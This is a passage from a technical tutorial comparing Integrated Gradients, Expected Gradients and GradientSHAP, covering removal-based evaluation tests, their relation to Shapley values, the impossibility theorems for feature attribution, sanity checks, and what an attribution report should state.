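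The results in *FRInGe* fit this pattern. Its insertion and deletion tests replace pixels with blurred ones. BlurIG, a variant of IG whose path gradually sharpens a blurred version of the image, is the best of the 11 methods in the full tables on both tests for all six networks. *FRInGe* suggests that the match between path and test may explain part of this result, but notes that confirming this would require tests with other replacements.

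In the recommendation study, removal means setting an interaction to zero. IG and GradientSHAP both use zero as the baseline there, so this definition of removal favors neither, although it may help both against methods that use a different baseline.

Removal also creates inputs that the model has never seen. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, say this is why such tests are unreliable, since the output may fall because the input is unfamiliar. Pandey and colleagues addressed this by training a second copy of each model on data where each past interaction had a 5 percent chance of being set to zero. They then removed 5 percent of the interactions at a time and measured the effect on this second model. However, the attributions came from the first model, and the two may not rely on the same interactions.

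Removing many features at once causes a different problem when their effects cancel out. Suppose the two most important features contribute 3 and −3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, while removing two minor features that contribute 1 each lowers it by 2. A ranking that puts the minor features first then scores better on the test. Jang and colleagues avoid this by removing features one at a time and adding up the size of every change, which gives 6 for the important pair and 2 for the minor pair.

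The same IG attributions can score differently depending on whether points are ranked by absolute or signed value. In the hospital records, removing the top 10 percent of points together left 97.4 percent of the predictions unchanged with the absolute ranking and 85.5 percent with the signed ranking. Lower is better here, so the signed ranking looks better. In the cumulative test, where higher is better, the absolute ranking looks better, with a score of 0.342 against 0.248. A comparison of IG with GradientSHAP should therefore use the same ranking for both.

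You can control most of these problems when you run the comparison on your own model. Both methods should get the same number of gradients, and GradientSHAP should run with several seeds so that sampling error isn't mistaken for a difference between methods. Repeating the test with zeros and with values from $D$ as replacements is also useful. If a different method does better when the replacement changes, the test is mostly measuring how well the baseline matches the replacement. The comparison should also include a random ranking to show how far either method is above chance.

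### Which method to use

Neither method is consistently more accurate in the published comparisons. IG with a suitable reference does about as well as EG, with slight differences in either direction, and both can do poorly. In the ERIG tests from the section on noise, adding noise to IG improved one measure of stability on every network but the other on only half of them, so those tests don't change this conclusion. The choice should therefore depend first on the reference and then on the practical constraints.

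IG on a fixed grid of path points suits users who need repeatable output. EG can also be repeatable if the user saves the baselines and path points. When $D$ is small, the user can remove the randomness by running IG from every baseline and averaging the results. With ten baselines and 50 steps each, this takes 500 gradients.

The compute budget matters most when it is small. With 50 gradients, IG can often attribute the difference in model output between the input and one reference quite precisely, whereas 50 random draws over a varied $D$ may leave even the signs of the attributions uncertain. With several hundred gradients, EG can cover many baselines using about as much computation as one careful IG calculation.

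The table starts with the question being asked and ends with the type of input. When two rows conflict, the higher one should usually take priority, since a precise answer to the wrong question is of little use. The last row is an exception because it rules out both methods for the inputs it describes.

| Situation | Method | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| One natural reference, such as an earlier forecast or the original version of an edited sentence | IG | That reference as the baseline, with fixed path points |
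| A few references that all matter | IG from each | Report the separate attributions beside their average |
| Comparison with a population, such as accepted loan applicants | EG, which is GradientSHAP with the noise off | A sample of that population as $D$, with one path point per baseline |
| Output must repeat exactly | IG, or EG with saved draws | Save the baselines, the path points and any noise |
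| About 50 gradients per input | IG | One baseline, then check the sum of the attributions |
| Several hundred gradients per input | Either | Choose by the reference |
| Attributions that jump after a tiny change in a continuous input | EG first, then GradientSHAP with noise | Compare the smoothed output with the real one |
| Images where dark or uniform areas may matter | EG | Training images or random noise images as $D$ |
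| Features that are mostly zero | IG or EG | The average row or sampled rows, not all zeros |
| Time series where zero or the average is a sensible reference | IG | Try both baselines and see whether the ranking changes |
| Banded inputs, or components that one run replaced with another | Neither | Shapley values from runs with old and new inputs |

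## What a finished attribution can be taken to show

A GradientSHAP attribution with small standard errors and the right total is an accurate average of gradients along the chosen paths. Even unlimited draws would not make it safe to conclude, as users often want to, that the numbers are SHAP values or that changing a feature would change the prediction.

### GradientSHAP and the Shapley value

Captum's documentation states that GradientShap "approximates SHAP values" under the assumptions that the input features are independent and the explanation model is linear. The second assumption means only that the explanation adds up the effects of the features, and it doesn't restrict the network itself.

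Suppose $f = x_1^2 x_2$ and the input is $(2, 1)$, with $(0, 0)$ as the only baseline and no noise. At path point $\alpha$, both entries of the gradient equal $4\alpha^2$, which averages 4/3 over the path. Multiplying this average by the differences between input and baseline, 2 and 1, gives an attribution of $(2.67, 1.33)$.

To compute the Shapley value, we instead switch each feature to its input value in one jump and average its credit over all orders of switching. The output stays at 0 until both features have switched, so the second one gets credit for all 4 units. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so the Shapley value is $(2, 2)$.

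Both of Captum's assumptions hold here, since features can't depend on each other when there is only one baseline, and both results are sums of feature effects. Still, more draws only bring GradientSHAP closer to $(2.67, 1.33)$. Noise of 0.5 changes that limit to $(2.83, 1.42)$, with the same two-to-one ratio.

Integrated Gradients (IG) computes the Aumann-Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for quantities that change gradually. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, relate it to the ordinary Shapley value by cutting each feature's change into $m$ equal steps and treating every step as a separate player. In the example, the ordinary Shapley value then gives the first feature $8/3 - 2/(3m)$, which is 2 with one step, 2.33 with two and 2.6 with ten. As the steps shrink, the paths given by the random orders approach the straight line that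 IG follows, and the attribution approaches $8/3$, or about 2.67.

| | One baseline | Average over baselines from $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature switches in one jump | Baseline Shapley | Random Baseline Shapley |
| All features change gradually together | IG (Aumann-Shapley) | Expected Gradients (EG) |

KernelSHAP, run with the usual background data, estimates the top right cell, and GradientSHAP without noise estimates the cell below it. GradientSHAP is therefore an estimator of the expected Shapley value, as Sarpong and Commey describe it, only for models where the two cells agree. They agree exactly when the model is a sum of single-feature functions and products of different features, such as $x_1 x_2$. The earlier example $x_1 x_2 + x_1^2$ is such a sum, so its attributions were also Shapley values.

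IG and Shapley values can differ even when the model is linear along the path. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(5, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the output rises steadily along the path and IG gives $(0, 1)$. The Shapley value is $(0.5, 0.5)$, because the output stays at 0 until both features have switched from their baseline values to their input values. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5, which does not follow from their definition.) For linearity to guarantee that the two methods agree, it would have to hold throughout the box between baseline and input, including the corners where only some features have switched.

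Neither value is simply the correct one. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, the two share most of their axioms, and one further axiom separates them. With the Shapley value, if a model never decreases in a feature, raising that feature never lowers its attribution. IG breaks this rule in the example above, where raising $x_1$ from 0.5 to 5 lowers its attribution from 0.5 to 0. IG instead guarantees that attributions are proportional to the feature values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, IG gives 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46.

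Users can measure how much GradientSHAP attributions differ from Shapley values for a particular network by computing Shapley values with the same baselines, either exactly if there are few features or by permutation sampling if there are more. If the two sets of attributions differ by more than their sampling error, the GradientSHAP result should be called Expected Gradients, not SHAP values.

### Two meanings of an absent feature

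Captum's other assumption, independence, concerns what it means for a feature to be absent. For a set $S$ of features that are present, there are two common definitions of the model's expected output:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D}\big[f(x_S,\, b_{\text{rest}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The first definition, called interventional, fills in the absent features from a baseline, regardless of the present features' values. The second, called conditional, averages only over inputs that have the same values for the present features. The two definitions agree when the features are independent.

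When features are correlated, the conditional definition can credit a feature that the model never uses. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model returns $y^2$ and ignores $x$. Nearly all the data is split equally between the rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, but a rare row $(5, 5)$ also occurs. For that row the output is 25, which is 22.5 above average. Knowing either feature identifies the row, so the conditional Shapley value gives each feature 11.25, while the interventional value gives $x$ zero.

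GradientSHAP also assigns zero attribution to $x$, as it does to every feature the model does not use. It therefore agrees with the interventional definition on this point for any choice of $D$.

Researchers disagree about which definition is better. As Sarpong and Commey describe the dispute, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour the interventional definition because conditioning treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional definition evaluates the model on combinations of values that never occur. Frye and colleagues propose a compromise that fills in absent features with realistic values from a generative model, but that model then needs checking too.

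The conditional definition is also hard to estimate. If each value in a row appears nowhere else in the data, conditioning on any feature leaves only that row, and all features get equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to a diabetes dataset had this effect. Averaging over similar rows instead of identical ones avoided it, but the attributions then depended on how similar the rows had to be.

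The interventional definition is the better choice for checking which inputs a model uses. Under this definition, if a lending model uses postcode but not ethnicity, ethnicity gets an attribution of zero. However, that zero does not show that the model treats ethnic groups alike, because postcode may almost determine ethnicity.

Shuffling each column of the background data separately would make the features independent, but it would also change what the attribution explains. Suppose $f = x_1 x_2$ and half the rows are $(0, 0)$ and half are $(1, 1)$. Shuffling lowers the average output from 0.5 to 0.25, so the attributions for the input $(1, 1)$ would sum to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

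The choice of definition may matter less to the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight Shapley variants that differ in how they treat absent features. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, no variant improved the reviewers' performance over having no explanation, but the explanations did make reviewers more confident. GradientSHAP was not tested, but its users should be wary of the same added confidence, since an attribution is not evidence that the prediction is correct.

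### Paths through inputs that do not exist

GradientSHAP doesn't mix features from the input and the baseline, but its path points can be just as artificial. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else, $x_2$ is any number, and the model is

$$f = x_1 + 6\,x_1(1 - x_1)(x_1 - x_2)$$

Every real person either is a homeowner or isn't, so $x_1$ is 0 or 1 and $x_1(1 - x_1)$ is zero. The model therefore returns $x_1$, and the second feature has no effect. The average gradient on the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ is $(2, -1)$, which is also the attribution. The second feature's −1 comes entirely from points where $x_1$ is between 0 and 1, which don't correspond to any real person. The Shapley value is $(1, 0)$ because it only uses inputs where $x_1$ is 0 or 1.

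Training does little to directly constrain a model's gradients where there are no data. Completeness still fixes the total of the attributions, which is 1 here, but how that total is split among the features can depend on model behaviour that never affects a real prediction.

This also makes manipulation possible. Sarpong and Commey describe attacks by Slack and colleagues on KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered inputs. In these attacks, the model discriminates against real people but not on the artificial inputs that the explanation method uses. The homeowner formula shows that a model's developer could similarly change GradientSHAP attributions without changing any prediction for real people.

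Points on a straight path are sometimes more realistic than the mixtures of input and baseline values that the Shapley value uses. Without noise, if one column is the total of several others in both the input and the baseline, it remains their total along the path. Switching columns one at a time breaks that relationship. For images, Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a path from a black baseline passes through darker versions of the picture, whereas the Shapley value uses pictures with some pixels blacked out.

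A straight path from baseline to input breaks nonlinear relationships between features. For example, a baseline person might be 1.50 metres tall and weigh 45 kilograms, with a body mass index (BMI) of 20, and an input person might be 2.00 metres tall and weigh 120 kilograms, with a BMI of 30. The midpoint has a height of 1.75 metres, a weight of 82.5 kilograms and a BMI of 25, but a real person of that height and weight would have a BMI of 26.9.

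A direct way to test a suspicious attribution is to change the feature in real rows and see whether the output changes. In the homeowner example, changing $x_2$ never changes the output, which shows that its attribution of −1 comes from the path.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

A positive attribution does not by itself show that raising the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attributions from a broad class of methods cannot support such conclusions without further assumptions about the model.

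Their theorem covers methods, including IG and SHAP, that satisfy completeness with respect to the average baseline output and a form of linearity. This linearity means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

The theorem also makes two assumptions about the setting:

- The feature can vary continuously within some distance $\delta$ of its current value, and at least some baselines lie outside that range.
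- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Now suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, using only the attribution. The theorem states that for any decision rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

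Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting the second. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the attribution has a better trade-off.

A model with one feature shows why. The input is 0 and the only baseline is 2. Model A equals $x$ between −1 and 1, and model B equals $-x$ there. Outside that range, both continue in straight lines that bring the output to −3 at $x = 2$. Completeness gives the feature the same attribution in both models:

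$$f(0) - f(2) = 0 - (-3) = 3$$

A small increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's, but the feature's attribution is 3 in both, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The general proof works the same way, by adjusting the model far from the input to give the attribution any desired value.

The theorem applies directly to EG because Bilodeau and colleagues define IG with an average over baselines. It does not apply as stated to GradientSHAP with noise, because the noise replaces the model's output at the input with a smoothed output, a case they do not cover.

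Adding noise does not avoid the theorem, however, because the construction still works. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, models A and B both still get an attribution of almost exactly 3, because the noise would have to exceed ten standard deviations to move the input outside the range from −1 to 1. In general, a change $h$ to the model outside the local range shifts the noisy attribution by $\mathbb{E}[h(x + e)] - \mathbb{E}[h(b)]$. A flexible network can make this shift any size unless the noisy inputs and the baselines have identical distributions outside that range.

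The result is about the worst case. It does not show that attributions are usually wrong for trained networks, or that they fail to divide up the difference from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that training may produce better-behaved models, so they also looked at averages and ran experiments.

The average-case result uses the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For $n = 2$ and $x = 1$, the gradient is positive when $a$ is above 0.5. If the baselines average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the attribution is positive only when $a$ is above 4. The gradient and the attribution therefore have opposite signs for about 31 percent of the models.

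The experiments used ten networks trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets. One task was to decide whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and the other was to decide whether the output was sensitive to the feature. The correct answers were determined by varying each feature by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to random.

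The experiments used IG with single baselines, not EG. Averaging over baselines might have changed the scores, but the underlying problem would remain, because comparing an input with distant baselines can reveal little about the effects of small changes near that input.

IG was never meant to answer questions about small changes, which is a reason not to use it for them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying cancer trials who took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results. The theorem shows that this inference needs separate support.

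They advise defining the task precisely and then testing it directly by running the model on changed inputs. To learn whether a higher income would lower an applicant's predicted risk, the bank can raise the income and run the model again. This takes many evaluations when many features change together. In their example, it takes about 20,000 evaluations to detect with 90 percent sensitivity whether a model responds to changes in ten pixels. For a single feature, though, they needed only 20 evaluations to compute the ground truth in their experiments. When the question is about a very small change, the gradient at the input is enough.

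### Randomising the model's weights

An attribution should at least depend on what the model has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing this by replacing the trained weights with random values, all at once or layer by layer, and recomputing the attribution. If the attribution hardly changes, it cannot be explaining the trained model.

In the published results that Sarpong and Commey collect, IG and SmoothGrad pass the check, while guided backpropagation, which alters how gradients flow back through ReLUs, fails. They list no results for EG or GradientSHAP. The results for the related methods IG and SmoothGrad are encouraging, but users should run the check on their own model.

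A GradientSHAP map can look similar after the network's weights are randomized because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline. If the image is a white bird on a black background and the baseline is black, only the bird can get credit, so the map outlines it even when the network is random. Repeating the randomization check with Captum's `multiply_by_inputs=False` removes this multiplication and shows whether the gradients themselves have changed.

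Sampling error can produce a false pass, because with only five draws, two maps from the same trained network may look different. The comparison needs a reference point, such as the rank correlation between two GradientSHAP runs on the trained network with different seeds. If that correlation is 0.95 and the correlation with the randomised network is 0.1, the map clearly depends on the trained weights. If the two trained runs correlate at only 0.2, a value of 0.1 is little evidence of that, and the user should take more draws before making the comparison.

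Passing the weight-randomization test shows that an attribution depends on the model's weights, but little else. An attribution with every sign reversed would also pass. A companion check trains a new model on shuffled labels and compares the two models' attributions to test whether they depend on the relationship between inputs and labels.

### Which axioms hold

Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey includes a table of the axioms that each attribution method satisfies. Its marks for GradientSHAP refer to a formula without noise, so the table below also covers the case with noise.

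| Property | Survey's mark | Noise off | Noise on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Satisfied | Holds | The smoothed output replaces the output at the input |
| An unused feature gets zero | Satisfied | Holds | Holds |
| Networks computing the same function get the same attribution | Satisfied | Holds | Holds |
| Linearity | Satisfied | Holds | Holds |
| Symmetric features get equal credit | Satisfied | Holds if they have equal values and $D$ is symmetric in them | Also needs equal noise on both |
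| If only one feature differs from the baseline and the output changes, that feature gets credit | Satisfied | Holds for a single baseline | Can fail |
| Consistency | Conditional | Can fail | Can fail |
| Continuity: the attribution does not jump as the input changes | Conditional | Can fail | Holds for ReLU networks |

Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every group of other features, the feature's attribution should not fall. With a zero baseline and an input of $(2, 1)$, the models $2x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ both give 4 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so each feature contributes the same amount in both models. But the second feature's attribution is 2 in the first model and 1.33 in the second. The survey makes consistency depend on adequate sampling, but these values are exact, so more sampling would not remove the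 violation.

The survey marks continuity as satisfied for IG and EG but conditional for GradientSHAP, even though it gives EG and GradientSHAP the same formula. "Conditional" is more accurate for all three. In the earlier example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, a tiny change in the input moved all of IG's credit from one feature to the other.

### What to report

The same survey proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Sarpong and Commey offer it as a proposal, not an established standard. Applied to GradientSHAP, it asks for the following:

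| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The model and its training data, the input, and whether the output is a probability, a logit or something else |
| 2. Features and display | Whether the features are pixels, regions, words or columns, and any grouping, absolute values, clipping or rescaling |
| 3. Baselines | The source of $D$, the number of rows and how they were selected |
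| 4. Meaning of absence | That the comparison is with whole baselines from $D$, with no conditioning on known features |
| 5. Path and sampling | Straight paths, with random or stratified points, and the number of points per baseline |
| 6. Axioms | Which properties hold with the chosen settings |
| 7. Approximation | The number of draws, the seeds, the standard errors and the gap between the sum and its expected value |
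| 8. Randomisation check | The result with random weights or labels, beside the agreement between ordinary runs |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each, including what replaced any removed features |
| 10. Known problems | Those that apply, such as correlated features or categories that the path cuts through |

None of the items explicitly covers the noise level, so a GradientSHAP report should state it and where the noise enters the calculation. Including the software's name and version also helps, because packages use different defaults.

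For the loan applicant from the section on baselines, the bank might report the central result as follows: "The model gives a default probability of 30 percent, compared with an average of 8 percent for 1,000 accepted applicants. Expected Gradients, with 256 draws and no added noise, attributes 9 of the 22 percentage points to income, with a standard error of 0.5." If the applicant asks how much a higher income would help, the bank should separately report the model's output at that income.
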